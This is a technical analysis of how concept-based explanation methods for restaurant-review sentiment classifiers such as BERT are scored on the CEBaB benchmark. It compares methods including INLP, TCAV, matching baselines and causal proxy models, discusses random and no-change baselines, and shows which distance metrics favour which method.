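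CausaLM and INLP (iterative nullspace projection) both try to delete a concept from the representation and measure how the predicted rating changes. CausaLM retrains the language model to remove the concept from its representation while keeping the other concept most correlated with it. INLP leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this ten times, although a new classifier does no better than chance after four or five rounds. Both methods receive only the concept's name, and both predict how the rating changes when a text stops expressing an opinion about that concept.

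### A different winner for each distance

These are the scores for BERT with five star ratings. Lower is better.

| Explainer | Information about the edit | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | new value, estimated values of all concepts | 0.81 | 0.61 | **0.44** |
| CONEXP | old and new value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | new value, estimated values of all concepts | **0.74** | 0.63 | 0.54 |
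| TCAV | concept only | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | concept only | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | concept only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | concept only | 0.80 | **0.59** | 0.73 |

The S-Learner has the lowest L2 distance, INLP the lowest cosine distance and Approx the lowest NormDiff. INLP leads Approx by only 0.02, which is too small to be meaningful because INLP's cosine score had a standard deviation of 0.03 across the five seeds. The other two leads are several times larger than the variation between seeds. That variation comes from retraining BERT, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different sample of reviews.

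These scores are a baseline from 2022, and later explainers have done much better. For BERT, Wu and colleagues compared their own surrogates with the best scores on each distance, which were 0.74, 0.59 and 0.44. No single explainer had achieved all three. Their surrogates scored 0.45, 0.35 and 0.24.

It may seem odd that the S-Learner beats Approx on L2 distance, because Approx runs N on a real review and the S-Learner never runs N on anything new. The formulas suggest a reason. Let m(x) be N's average output over reviews with the same concept values as x, and let r(x) = N(x) − m(x) be the part of the output that those values don't account for. A generally enthusiastic writer, for example, might get a higher rating than the four concepts would suggest. Suppose that the S-Learner has learned m perfectly, and that Approx finds a review z with the same concept values as the edited text x'. The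 errors are then

S-Learner: r(x') − r(x)

Approx: r(x') − r(z).

The original and edited texts usually share most of their wording, so r(x') and r(x) tend to be similar and partly cancel. The matched review z is by someone else and about a different dinner, so there is no reason to expect its peculiarities to cancel. The S-Learner's imperfect regression adds errors in practice, but the benefit of partial cancellation could outweigh them.

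Approx does better on NormDiff, probably for a related reason. The S-Learner predicts a difference between two averages, and averaging smooths out large changes. Approx subtracts one real output of N from another, so its predicted changes vary in size about as much as the true changes do.

### How far the distances agree

Abraham and colleagues write that the three distances give "subtly different but largely converging results." For this black box, a rough check against the table supports that claim for L2 and cosine distance, but NormDiff gives a substantially different ranking. The seven explainers form 21 pairs, and L2 and cosine distance agree on the better explainer in 17 of them, with one tie on L2 distance. L2 distance and NormDiff agree in only 11, and cosine distance and NormDiff in 13. Two unrelated rankings would agree in about half.

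INLP and ConceptSHAP account for most of the disagreement between the three distances. INLP ranks first on cosine distance and sixth on NormDiff. Its directions were far from perfect, yet its L2 distance of 0.80 is not far above its NormDiff of 0.73, which suggests that it usually predicted changes that were much too small. ConceptSHAP ranks last on L2 and cosine distance but third on NormDiff, ahead of CONEXP, because it predicted changes of a plausible size that mostly went in the wrong direction. Someone who looked only at NormDiff would therefore prefer ConceptSHAP to INLP, even though INLP scores better on the other two distances.

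The results for other black boxes are mixed. For RoBERTa, the best method on each of the three distances is the same as for BERT. For GPT-2, the S-Learner is best or tied for best on all three, so the choice of distance hardly affects which method ranks first. For the LSTM, the S-Learner is best on L2 distance, ties with Approx on cosine distance and is narrowly worse than Approx on NormDiff. The distances disagree most clearly for RoBERTa with three classes, where TCAV ties for the lowest L2 distance, 0.55, but has a cosine distance of 0.99. Its predictions were close to zero, which keeps L2 distance low when the true effects are small.

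Abraham and colleagues also conclude that Approx is the best method for capturing both the direction and the size of effects. This is fair if cosine distance and NormDiff are considered separately. But on L2 distance, which combines direction and size for each edit, the S-Learner did better for all four black boxes with five classes. The broader conclusion, that a simple search for a similar review matched or beat most of the published methods, is more secure. Abraham and colleagues list only Approx, the S-Learner and INLP on the project's public leaderboard.

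### Two classes instead of five

The two-class version labels one- and two-star reviews negative and four- and five-star reviews positive, and it excludes three-star reviews. For BERT, using this version reverses the order of the two leading explainers on L2 distance.

| | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx, five classes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner, five classes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
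| Approx, two classes | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| S-Learner, two classes | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Approx becomes much better on L2 distance and NormDiff but worse on cosine distance. Cosine distance here depends only on whether the predicted change has the wrong sign, no matter how small the true change is.

The human ratings suggest why many of the changes are small. Abraham and colleagues coded a positive review as 1 and a negative one as 0. On that scale, changing the food from negative to positive raised the rating by 0.77 on average, compared with 0.25 for service, 0.14 for ambiance and 0.08 for noise. Most edits to service, ambiance or noise therefore don't change whether a review is positive or negative. BERT is also very accurate on this task, with a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights the classes equally) of 0.97, against 0.70 with five classes. A classifier this accurate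 tends to put nearly all its probability on one class, both before and after such an edit.

An invented example shows how this affects the two explainers. N gives a review a 0.995 probability of being positive, and editing the review to describe bad service lowers this to 0.990. Approx finds a different favourable review with bad service, for which N returns 0.997, so it predicts a rise of 0.002 when N's output fell by 0.005. The sign is wrong, so the cosine distance is 2, the worst possible value, but the L2 distance is only 0.01. The S-Learner's regression has learned that bad service generally makes a positive rating less likely, so it predicts a fall of 0.17. Its cosine distance is 0, the best possible value, but its L2 distance is 0.23.

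CONEXP is more extreme than the S-Learner because it ignores the review entirely, yet it had the lowest cosine distance for BERT with two classes. Its distance was 0.64 and the S-Learner's was 0.66, a difference within the variation between seeds. Knowing whether an edit makes a concept better or worse is often enough to guess the sign of the edit's effect. But CONEXP's L2 distance was 0.51, more than twice that of Approx.

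### Methods built for another purpose

Some of the low-ranking methods were not designed to predict how a particular edit affects a particular review. TCAV originally computed the percentage of inputs for which moving in a concept's direction raises a class's score. ConceptSHAP originally divided credit for a model's accuracy among concepts. INLP was designed to remove protected attributes, such as gender, from word representations. CausaLM estimates causal effects, but only for removing a concept, and only as an average over a dataset. These methods' scores may therefore mainly reflect how well Abraham and colleagues adapted them to the task.

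A common test needs every method to return one number per class for one review, so the researchers dropped CausaLM's averaging and replaced accuracy with class probabilities in ConceptSHAP. For TCAV, they used the rate of change itself instead of counting how often it was positive, an option mentioned in the original TCAV paper. They then applied tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, because TCAV's rates of change are not differences between probabilities. To check that ConceptSHAP's four concept directions held enough information, they gave only those directions to a small network, which recovered more than 90 percent of each black box's accuracy above chance.

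These steps put the outputs in the right format, but the values may still not be comparable to real changes in probability. After tanh, TCAV's numbers need not sum to zero, whereas real changes in class probabilities must. They also describe a rate of change per step, and nothing determines how many steps correspond to bad food becoming good. L2 distance and NormDiff therefore penalise TCAV for not matching a scale it was never designed to match. Cosine distance is fairer because it largely ignores scale, but TCAV still scored 1.00 on it.

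The missing information about the edit may explain that score better. If a review gives no opinion about noise, one editor might add praise for the quiet room and another might add a complaint about the din. TCAV receives only the word "noise" both times, so it makes the same prediction for both edits. If the true effects point in opposite directions, the two cosine distances average 1 whatever TCAV predicts. The same limit applies to the other three methods that receive only the concept's name. Abraham and colleagues attribute much of the success of Approx and the S-Learner to the extra information they receive.

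ConceptSHAP's predictions can also have the wrong sign, because its formula measures what a concept adds to the output. If a review praises the food, that contribution favours high ratings, but removing the praise pushes N towards low ones, so even a perfect estimate of the contribution would point the wrong way. Reversing every prediction reduces the mean cosine distance from 1.11 to 2 − 1.11 = 0.89. That is still worse than Approx, CONEXP, the S-Learner, CausaLM and INLP, so the sign can't fully explain ConceptSHAP's poor score.

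INLP and CausaLM predict the effect of removing a concept, but many edits don't remove anything. In 39 percent of CEBaB's pairs, one text is positive about the concept and the other is negative. For BERT, removing a complaint about the food raised the predicted rating by 1.00 star on average, while turning it into praise raised the rating by 1.90. A method that predicted the removal perfectly would get the direction of the second edit roughly right but predict only about half its size. If the original text expresses no opinion about the concept, there is nothing to remove, so the method should predict no change. Both cases are consistent with INLP's scores for BERT, where it had the best cosine distance but a poor NormDiff.

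Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP did well on direction because it works directly on the original model, as Approx does. Another possibility is that INLP did well because it subtracts N's real output on the original text, which can give even an uninformative estimate a low cosine distance. But CausaLM subtracts the same output and had a cosine distance of 0.78, so the subtraction can't be the whole explanation. INLP also did poorly on GPT-2, where its cosine distance was 1.00.

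Given this objection, the low scores are weak evidence about how well TCAV does its original task of finding which concepts matter across a dataset. They are still good evidence against using the converted methods to predict what a specific edit will do, since a user with that question would face the same missing information. Toker and colleagues later made a similar distinction in their own benchmark, where they scored the combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV only on its ranking of concepts over a whole dataset. They tested LEACE, a newer erasure method, only on predicting diseases from patients' descriptions, where removing a concept clearly means that the patient doesn't have the symptom. They considered erasure ill-defined for a change from one gender or occupation to another.

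LEACE did poorly even on this fairer task. Its error, averaged over the three distances, was 0.65, while five matching methods had errors between 0.36 and 0.52. The comparison isn't exact, because LEACE needs access to a model's internals and the researchers could apply it to only three of their five black boxes. Still, the result suggests that a fairer task is not enough to make erasure competitive with finding a similar text.

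## Scores that need no knowledge of the model

The rankings so far compare explainers only with one another. To judge whether an L2 distance of 0.81 reflects any information about the black box, we also need the score of an explainer that uses none. An explainer can score well below √2 (about 1.41), the largest possible distance between two sets of probabilities, without any useful information, so 0.81 may be less impressive than it looks.

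Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, raises the same problem in another setting. An earlier study compared the direction that a language model uses for refusing requests before and after quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely, and found a cosine similarity of 0.996. Varshney measured a smaller model and found that two estimates of the same direction, made from different prompts, have a cosine similarity of only 0.978 to 0.994 because of sampling noise. The strength of 0.996 as evidence therefore depends on the number of prompts, which the earlier study did not report. The corresponding missing number for explainers is the score of an uninformed prediction.

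### Two random explainers

Abraham and colleagues included a random explainer that draws two random probability vectors and returns their difference. Wu and colleagues used another. They picked a training review at random, ran N on it and subtracted N's output on the original review. These are the scores for BERT with five classes:

| | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two random vectors | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
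| Random training review | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Best explainer of 2022 on each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The random review has a better cosine distance than all seven explainers that Abraham and colleagues tested. The same is true for the other three black boxes, where the random review scores 0.53 to 0.57 and the best explainer 0.58 to 0.64. This baseline runs N but ignores the edit, so it makes the same kind of prediction whether the editor praised the food or complained about the noise.

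The first baseline has a cosine distance of 1.00 for a simple geometric reason. Swapping its two random vectors reverses the prediction, and the cosine distances of a prediction and its reverse from the true effect always add up to 2. Both orders are equally likely, so the average is 1 for any true effect.

### Why a random review points partly in the right direction

The following explanation is an inference from the formulas; Wu and colleagues do not report it. Let X, Y and Z be N's outputs on the original, edited and random reviews, respectively. The true effect is Y − X and the predicted effect is Z − X, so both contain X.

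Suppose first that X, Y and Z are independent draws from the same distribution. Write x, y and z for their deviations from the mean output, and V for the average squared length of such a deviation. Then

(Y − X) · (Z − X) = y · z − y · x − x · z + x · x.

The first three terms average zero because the draws are independent, and the last averages V. The squared lengths of Y − X and Z − X each average 2V. The expected inner product is therefore half the expected squared length, so the cosine and the cosine distance are both about 0.5. These values are approximate because averaging a ratio generally gives a different result from dividing the averages.

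An edited review is not really independent of the original, but a triangle with corners X, Y and Z takes care of this. The random review has no special connection to either of the other two texts, so Z is typically about as far from X as from Y. In a triangle with two equal sides, the cosine of the angle at X is half the base divided by the side. If m is the typical length of the true effect and R is the typical distance from Z to Y, then

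cosine distance ≈ 1 − m / (2R).

When edits change N's output as much as switching to a random review would, m equals R and the result is 0.5. Smaller effects bring the result closer to 1.

Wu and colleagues also got a low cosine distance, 0.52, from an untrained network with random weights. They tested it as a check on their causal proxy models, which are surrogates with the same architecture as N, and it shared that architecture. Its macro-F1 as a classifier was 0.08, which is what a network would get by giving every review the same rating if that rating was correct for a quarter of them.

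They then used the black box itself as the proxy, again without training. This network matches N perfectly on unedited reviews, but its cosine distance was 0.86, probably because the method simulates an edit by swapping in part of another review's internal representation, and without training the swap barely changes the output. The predicted effect is therefore a very short vector whose direction is almost arbitrary. By contrast, the random network's output is unrelated to N(x), so its score benefits from the shared N(x) as a random review's does.

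This also suggests why a matched review can have a worse cosine distance than a random one (0.60 against 0.53 for BERT in Wu and colleagues' tests). Suppose an edit changes N's output from (0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to (0, 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1). A well-matched review gives (0, 0, 0.05, 0.85, 0.1), and a random one gives (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). The matched review is much closer to N's new output, with an L2 distance of 0.21 against 1.17. But it moves the four-star probability slightly up instead of down, so its cosine distance is 2, while the random review's is 0.59.

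### Predicting no change

The simplest uninformed explainer predicts zero for every class. Its L2 distance and NormDiff both equal the length of the true effect, so their means equal the mean effect length. Its cosine distance is undefined. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues list this baseline, but its mean L2 distance and NormDiff can be estimated from the other scores they report.

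TCAV, which measures how fast each class's score rises along a concept's direction, scored 0.82, 1.00 and 0.78 for BERT. If an explainer's predictions are very short and point in no consistent direction, its mean L2 distance is close to the mean length of the true effects, and its NormDiff is lower by roughly the mean length of the predictions. If TCAV's predictions fit this description, the true effects have a mean length of about 0.82 and the predictions about 0.04. The untrained copy of the black box has an L2 distance of 0.80 and a NormDiff of 0.76, which supports the estimate.

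The same reading explains why TCAV's NormDiff was good with two classes but worse than random with five, a pattern that Abraham and colleagues noticed but did not explain. For BERT, TCAV's NormDiff was 0.30 with two classes and 0.78 with five, and its L2 distance was 0.31 and 0.82. TCAV probably predicted almost no change in both cases, which is nearly right for most edits with two classes but not with five.

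Taking TCAV's L2 distance as m and the random review's L2 distance as R also provides a check on the triangle formula.

| Black box | m | R | Cosine distance from the formula | Reported cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The formula's estimates are all slightly low but within 0.03, which is good for such a rough argument. So most of the random review's success on cosine distance seems to come from the shared N(x).

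### How much the published methods gained

Most of the 2022 explainers did little or no better on L2 distance for BERT than predicting no change, which scores an estimated 0.82. CONEXP scored 0.82, Approx 0.81 and INLP 0.80, differences too small to mean much when the baseline is itself an estimate. CausaLM (0.86) and ConceptSHAP (1.25) did worse than predicting no change. Only the S-Learner was clearly better, at 0.74, about 10 percent lower. Approx appears to do worse than predicting no change for GPT-2 (0.72 against about 0.68) and for the LSTM (0.86 against about 0.78).

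Comparing these results with Abraham and colleagues' random explainer makes them look better than they are. Six of the seven methods beat the random explainer's 0.94, which is worse than the score for predicting no effect. This is because a random vector unrelated to the true effect adds its own squared length to the squared error.

Approx does better on the other distances. Its NormDiff of 0.44 is well below the random review's 0.55, so matching on concept values gives useful information about the size of an effect. The S-Learner's NormDiff of 0.54 is about the same as the random review's. None of the seven explainers beats the random review on all three distances, but the best causal proxy models do so easily.

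Without a floor, a result can also look worse than its competitors when it isn't. Wu and colleagues gave a trained proxy a randomly chosen review instead of one with the requested concept value, and wrote that the proxy "fails catastrophically". For BERT, proxies trained on matched reviews instead of human edits scored 0.74, 0.53 and 0.54 in this random-review test. That is as good as the S-Learner on L2 distance and NormDiff and better on cosine distance.

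Another of their baselines doesn't use N. For each concept change, it returns the average change in the ratings that people gave to the training reviews. With human-written edits, it scored 0.81, 0.69 and 0.62 for BERT. A version that uses N's outputs instead of people's ratings on the same pairs scored 0.80, 0.69 and 0.64. The scores barely differ, presumably because BERT had learned to reproduce people's ratings. A score of this size is therefore not evidence that an explainer has found anything specific to the black box.

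Both versions also gain little over predicting no change, probably because the same edit has different effects on different reviews. Better food might move one review from one star to three and another from three to five. The first raises the probability of three stars and the second lowers it, so the average change for that class is zero.

### The floor moves with the data

Gat and colleagues report a higher cosine distance for random matching, 0.62 for BERT, even though their version uses more information, choosing only among reviews that already have the new value of the edited concept. By the triangle formula, 0.62 corresponds to a typical effect about three-quarters as long as R, compared with nearly the full length in Wu and colleagues' test. The typical effect may be shorter because Gat and colleagues weight all concept changes equally, which gives more weight to edits to noise and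 ambiance, and these usually have smaller effects. But they also used a different set of candidate reviews, so the cause is uncertain.

One matching method did much worse than random, with a cosine distance of 0.79 for BERT. It used a text encoder trained to predict star ratings and picked the candidate most similar to the original review. A candidate with a similar rating gives an output close to N(x), so this method probably has the same problem as the untrained proxy, predicting small effects whose direction is mostly noise.

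The floor is higher still on a second dataset, which Gat and colleagues built from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, rewrote the tweets to change the writer's apparent age, gender or job. The researchers explained two black boxes that classify a tweet's stance. For the one that responded only weakly to these properties, a random tweet had a cosine distance of 0.85 and their purpose-trained matcher scored 0.84. A score of 0.84 on restaurant reviews would be far worse than random, so cosine distances from different datasets are not comparable without their floors.

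### Averaging ten matches instead of finding a better one

An explainer can also run N on several texts and average the predicted effects. Gat and colleagues found that using ten texts instead of one lowered the average error of every method they tested, including random matching. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the error (measured as L2 distance) was 0.88 with one random match and 0.70 with ten. Their trained matcher, which learns to find reviews that resemble the edited text, scored 0.66 with one match. Averaging therefore achieved most of the error reduction that training did, even though the ten reviews were still chosen at random.

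On the tweets, for the black box with weak effects, averaging ten random tweets worked about as well as using one tweet from the trained matcher. The ten random tweets scored 0.46, 0.82 and 0.36, and the matcher's tweet scored 0.46, 0.84 and 0.36.

The arithmetic is simple if the outputs are again independent. The original output cancels, so the error with one match is Y − Z, and its expected square is V + V = 2V. Averaging K matches divides only the second part by K:

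expected squared error = V + V/K.

With ten matches this is 1.1V, so the root mean squared error should be multiplied by √(1.1/2), or 0.74. That would reduce DistilBERT's error from 0.88 to 0.65, but the actual error was 0.70. The measured factor was 0.80 or 0.81 for all five black boxes that Gat and colleagues explained.

At least part of the discrepancy arises because the published scores average the distances, not their squares. Suppose that N always puts all its probability on one of five equally common ratings. A single random match is right a fifth of the time and otherwise has an L2 distance of 1.41, so its mean distance is 1.13. Averaging very many matches gives each rating a probability of 0.2, which is always 0.89 from the right answer. The mean distance therefore falls to 0.79 of its single-match value, while the root mean squared distance falls to 0.71 of its own. Any systematic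 difference between the candidate reviews and the edited ones would also limit the improvement, since averaging can't remove it.

Cosine distance improves too. Averaging shortens the prediction vector without changing its expected inner product with the true effect, so the cosine should rise by a factor of about 1/0.74, or 1.35. For BERT, cosine distance should therefore fall from 0.62 to 0.49, and the actual score was 0.51.

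As the number of random matches grows, the estimate for every edited text approaches the same value, N's average output over the candidates. This is the hedging described earlier, which lowers the expected error but doesn't show how N would respond to this particular review. If averaging ten reviews reduced the error by the same proportion in Wu and colleagues' test, their random baseline would go from 0.84 to about 0.68 on L2 distance, better than every 2022 explainer. This extrapolates between two different set-ups, but the experiment would be easy to run.

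Averaging can also help for a better reason. It reduces the influence of accidental changes, which differ across ten rewrites of the same review, while keeping what is specific to the review. For DistilBERT, this lowered the best rewriting model's L2 distance from 0.38 to 0.32. Gat and colleagues attribute the gains to this noise reduction and recommend averaging as standard practice. Averaging over more matches involves a trade-off, because each further match resembles the edited text less. The trained matcher's error started to rise at around 20 matches, and by about 100 it was back to the level of a single match.

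A comparison between explainers should therefore use the same number of texts for each. For DistilBERT, the trained matcher's lead over random matching was 0.22 with one text each and 0.14 with ten. Comparing ten trained matches with one random match would give a lead of 0.32, much of it due to averaging.

### Baselines worth reporting

Four simple baselines cover the cases above. None requires training a new model, although the last needs pairs of original and edited training texts.

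| Baseline | Predicted effect | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| No change | zero for every class | a low L2 distance that comes from small true effects |
| Random text | N's output on a random text, minus N(x) | a low cosine distance that comes from the shared N(x) |
| Average output | N's average output, minus N(x) | an improvement that comes from hedging or averaging |
| Average effect | the mean effect of the same concept change in training pairs | predictions that make no use of the individual text |

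The baselines need the same test pairs and the same weighting of concept changes as the explainer. If the explainer averages ten texts, the random baseline should average ten as well. Reporting the explainer's percentage improvement over the best baseline for each distance also helps, since an error of 0.45 is a large improvement when predicting no change scores 0.82 but a small one when it scores 0.46.

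A mean score can still obscure how often an explainer does better than chance. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty use randomization tests to compare explanations with matched random ones, and report win rates with confidence intervals. They test methods that score parts of the input, but the same approach applies directly to predictions about edits. For each edit, an evaluator can check whether the explainer's prediction is closer to the true effect than a prediction based on a random text, and report how often it is.

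## Surrogates trained on a model's counterfactual outputs

The seven explainers tested in 2022 had to predict how an edit changes N's output without having seen an example of such a change. Later that year, Wu and colleagues proposed the causal proxy model, a surrogate that learns from such examples. It starts as a copy of N, with the same architecture and weights. Training then leaves N fixed and adjusts the copy until it can predict roughly what N would return for an edited review, given the original review and a description of the edit.

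### A copy with two losses

Write P for the proxy. One loss keeps it close to N on original texts:

L_mimic = CE( N(x), P(x) )

CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p stands for N's probabilities and q for P's. It is lowest when the two agree. Wu and colleagues first flatten both sets of probabilities slightly, which is standard in distillation and gives unlikely classes more influence.

The other loss needs a training pair, an original input x and an edited version x'. It trains P to match N's output on x' without receiving x' as input. The two variants of P differ in how they receive information about the edit.

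The token variant appends an artificial word t to the review. There is one such word for each concept and new value, twelve in all, and each acquires its meaning during training:

L_token = CE( N(x'), P(x; t) )

For the lobster review, P reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" followed by the token for "food: negative". The loss compares P's output with (0.22, 0.46, 0.23, 0.07, 0.02), N's output for the review with terrible lobster. The total loss is L_mimic + 3 × L_token. At test time, the predicted effect is P(x; t) − N(x), which can be computed without edited text.

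The hidden-state variant reserves part of the network for each concept. BERT has twelve layers, and each layer represents each token by 768 numbers. Wu and colleagues took the vector for the first token in layer 10 and assigned 192 of its numbers to each of the four concepts. To simulate bad food in the lobster review, they run P on some other review with bad food, called the source s, and copy the 192 numbers for food. They then run P on the lobster review, overwrite its food numbers with the copied ones, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If H is the slice for the edited concept, the loss is

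L_swap = CE( N(x'), P[H ← H(s)](x) )

The source may differ from the lobster review in every other respect. If the food slice also held information about ambiance, the swap would bring in the source's ambiance and push the output away from the target, in which the decor is still excellent. Minimising the loss over many sources therefore pushes the network to keep the relevant information about food, and nothing else, in the food slice. An additional loss, L_label, trains a small classifier to read each concept's value from its slice. The total loss is L_mimic + L_label + 3 × L_swap. At test time, the predicted effect is P[H ← H(s)](x) − N(x), with the source s drawn from the training reviews.

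The swap comes from interchange intervention training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced this method to make a network follow a sequence of steps that a person has specified. Its toy example is a network that computes "A and B" by adding two internal values and outputting "true" if the total exceeds 1. For the input (true, true) the values are 0.50 and 0.55, and for (true, false) they are 0.45 and 0.05. The network gets all four possible inputs right. But copying the first value from the run on (true, false) into the run on (true, true) lowers the total to 1.00 and changes the output to "false", even though A is true in both. Six of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer, and a single training step on one of them corrects all six.

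Geiger and colleagues prove that if this kind of loss is zero, the specified steps are an accurate high-level description of the network's computation. The guarantee doesn't apply to causal proxy models, because nobody has specified the steps for them, the targets come from imperfect edits, and the loss never reaches zero.

### Results with human edits and with matched reviews

Wu and colleagues trained proxies for the same four black boxes, with five classes and three random seeds. They used two kinds of training pairs. CEBaB's human edits gave 19,684 pairs. Since few datasets contain edits, they also used concept labels to make 74,574 pairs from the 1,755 unedited training reviews, pairing reviews that have the same labels on three concepts and different labels on the fourth.

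They compared the proxies with GPT-3, which rewrote each test review after seeing a few example pairs in its prompt, six human-edited ones or four sampled ones. About 4,000 rewrites cost around $50 for each kind of prompt. These are the scores for BERT:

| Training or example pairs | Explainer | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best of 2022 on each distance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
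| Sampled | S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Sampled | GPT-3 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Sampled | Token proxy | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Sampled | Hidden-state proxy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Human edits | S-Learner | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Human edits | GPT-3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Human edits | Token proxy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Human edits | Hidden-state proxy | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

With human edits, the token proxy's L2 distance for BERT is about 45 percent below 0.82, the estimated score for predicting no change. The reduction is 46 percent for RoBERTa, 40 percent for GPT-2 and 33 percent for the LSTM. These large improvements hold on all three distances.

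Both variants beat the best earlier scores by a large margin in nearly every setting. Wu and colleagues write that this holds in every setting, but for RoBERTa, the hidden-state proxy trained on sampled pairs has a NormDiff of 0.45, which only equals the best score of 2022.

GPT-3 is a closer competitor. With human edits in its prompt, it is within 0.03 of the token proxy on every distance for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For the LSTM, it beats both proxies on all three distances. GPT-3 used six examples per prompt, while the proxies trained on thousands of pairs for each black box. Once trained, though, the proxies are cheaper to run.

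Sampled pairs hurt GPT-3 far more than they hurt the proxies, probably because it imitates its examples. One prompt pairs a remark that the food was "decent but not great" with a review that begins "Lovely evening - good service and wonderful food." GPT-3 tends to write a new review after examples like this, instead of editing the old one. For example, it replaced a couple's long complaint about a celebrity chef's restaurant with "The service was amazing and the food was alright."

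### What a proxy learns from sampled pairs

A proxy probably learns different things from the two kinds of pairs. This is an inference from the losses, and Wu and colleagues don't discuss it. Each review has about 42 sampled pairs, so the same review and edit often appear with several different matches. The proxy then has several targets for one input, and its cross-entropy is lowest when it returns roughly the average of N's outputs on the matches. The targets don't depend on the rest of the original review, because only the concept labels determined which reviews matched.

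A proxy trained this way would resemble Approx, the matching baseline, but would average many matches instead of using one. The L2 scores are consistent with this. Across the four black boxes, the sampled-pair proxies have 0.71 to 0.81 times the L2 distance of Approx, and Gat and colleagues measured a factor of about 0.8 when they averaged ten random reviews instead of using one. This would also explain why GPT-3 has a better NormDiff than the sampled-pair proxies for BERT and RoBERTa, because averaging makes predicted changes smaller and GPT-3's predictions use N's output on a single text.

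A human edit, by contrast, keeps most of the original wording, so the proxy can learn to carry over features of the review that the four concepts don't capture, such as the writer's general enthusiasm. If this explanation is right, such review-specific information accounts for most of the fall in BERT's L2 distance from 0.60 to 0.45.

### Whether the comparison with earlier methods is fair

The proxies learned from pairs of texts and the explainers of 2022 did not, so the extra data might explain the proxies' gains. But Wu and colleagues report that the S-Learner barely improves when it receives the same data. With human edits, its L2 distance falls from 0.74 to 0.73 and its cosine distance from 0.63 to 0.60. They conclude that the gains come from training explicitly on N's counterfactual outputs and not from having more data.

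The S-Learner is a weak control, though, because it receives the edited reviews as separate texts and cannot learn from which texts belong together. The sampled-pair proxies are a better test of the objection. They trained only on unedited reviews and concept labels, yet reached 0.60, about halfway from 0.74 to 0.45. The rest of the improvement required edited texts, so the proxies both use the available data better and benefit from better data.

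Removing one loss at a time from the hidden-state variant, with human edits and BERT, gives more direct evidence:

| Version | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Without L_label | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without L_swap | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Without L_swap, the errors return to the level of the 2022 explainers, and the L2 distance is barely better than predicting no change. This version still trains a classifier to read the concept's value from the slice. So even if the slice contains the information, the later layers don't necessarily use it in the way a swap requires.

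Another objection is that one of the three test metrics also determined when training stopped. Wu and colleagues regularly computed the mean cosine distance on CEBaB's development set and ended training when it had stopped improving. Using development data this way is normal, and the stopping rule can't account for most of the gain, because the version without L_swap used the same training regime and still had a cosine distance of 0.60. L2 distance and NormDiff, which the rule did not use, improved about as much.

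The stopping rule has two less obvious consequences. The development pairs are human edits, so even the "sampled" proxies needed some edited texts, if only to decide when to stop. The rule may also select a bad network when training isn't working, because an uninformative prediction can have a fairly low cosine distance. This may have happened with RoBERTa. Without L_swap, its proxy had a cosine distance of 0.53, the same as a random review, and its macro-F1 as a classifier fell from 0.71 to 0.39.

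The choice of slice is more questionable. Wu and colleagues tried several layers and slice widths and used the best ones for their main results, but they describe the scores they compared as test-set scores. If that description is accurate, the hidden-state proxy's results are slightly too favourable. The token variant has no slice to choose and does about as well, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of slice.

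### A surrogate as complicated as its target

People usually build surrogates because they are easier to interpret than the black box, but a causal proxy model for BERT is another BERT. All it gives a user directly is a predicted change in five probabilities. Wu and colleagues respond to this objection in two ways.

One is to deploy the proxy in place of N. Most proxies classify reviews about as well as the black boxes they copy: for BERT, the macro-F1 is 0.70 for the original, 0.70 for the token proxy and 0.69 for the hidden-state proxy, both trained on human edits. To test how well a proxy explains itself, Wu and colleagues replaced N with P in the ICaCE-Error, so that the true effect became P(x') − P(x). These are the self-explanation scores for BERT, with the scores for explaining N in brackets:

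| Proxy | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, sampled pairs | 0.63 (0.63) | 0.46 (0.46) | 0.39 (0.39) |
| Hidden-state, sampled pairs | 0.52 (0.60) | 0.45 (0.45) | 0.33 (0.38) |
| Token, human edits | 0.42 (0.45) | 0.34 (0.35) | 0.23 (0.24) |
| Hidden-state, human edits | 0.38 (0.45) | 0.30 (0.36) | 0.22 (0.27) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that both variants explain themselves better than they explain N. This is true in most cases for the hidden-state proxy, but the token proxy trained on sampled pairs has identical scores on the two tasks for all four black boxes. An L2 distance of 0.38 is also a sizeable error for a network predicting its own behaviour. Replacing N with the proxy would avoid the need to explain a different model, but the proxy would still often predict its own behaviour incorrectly.

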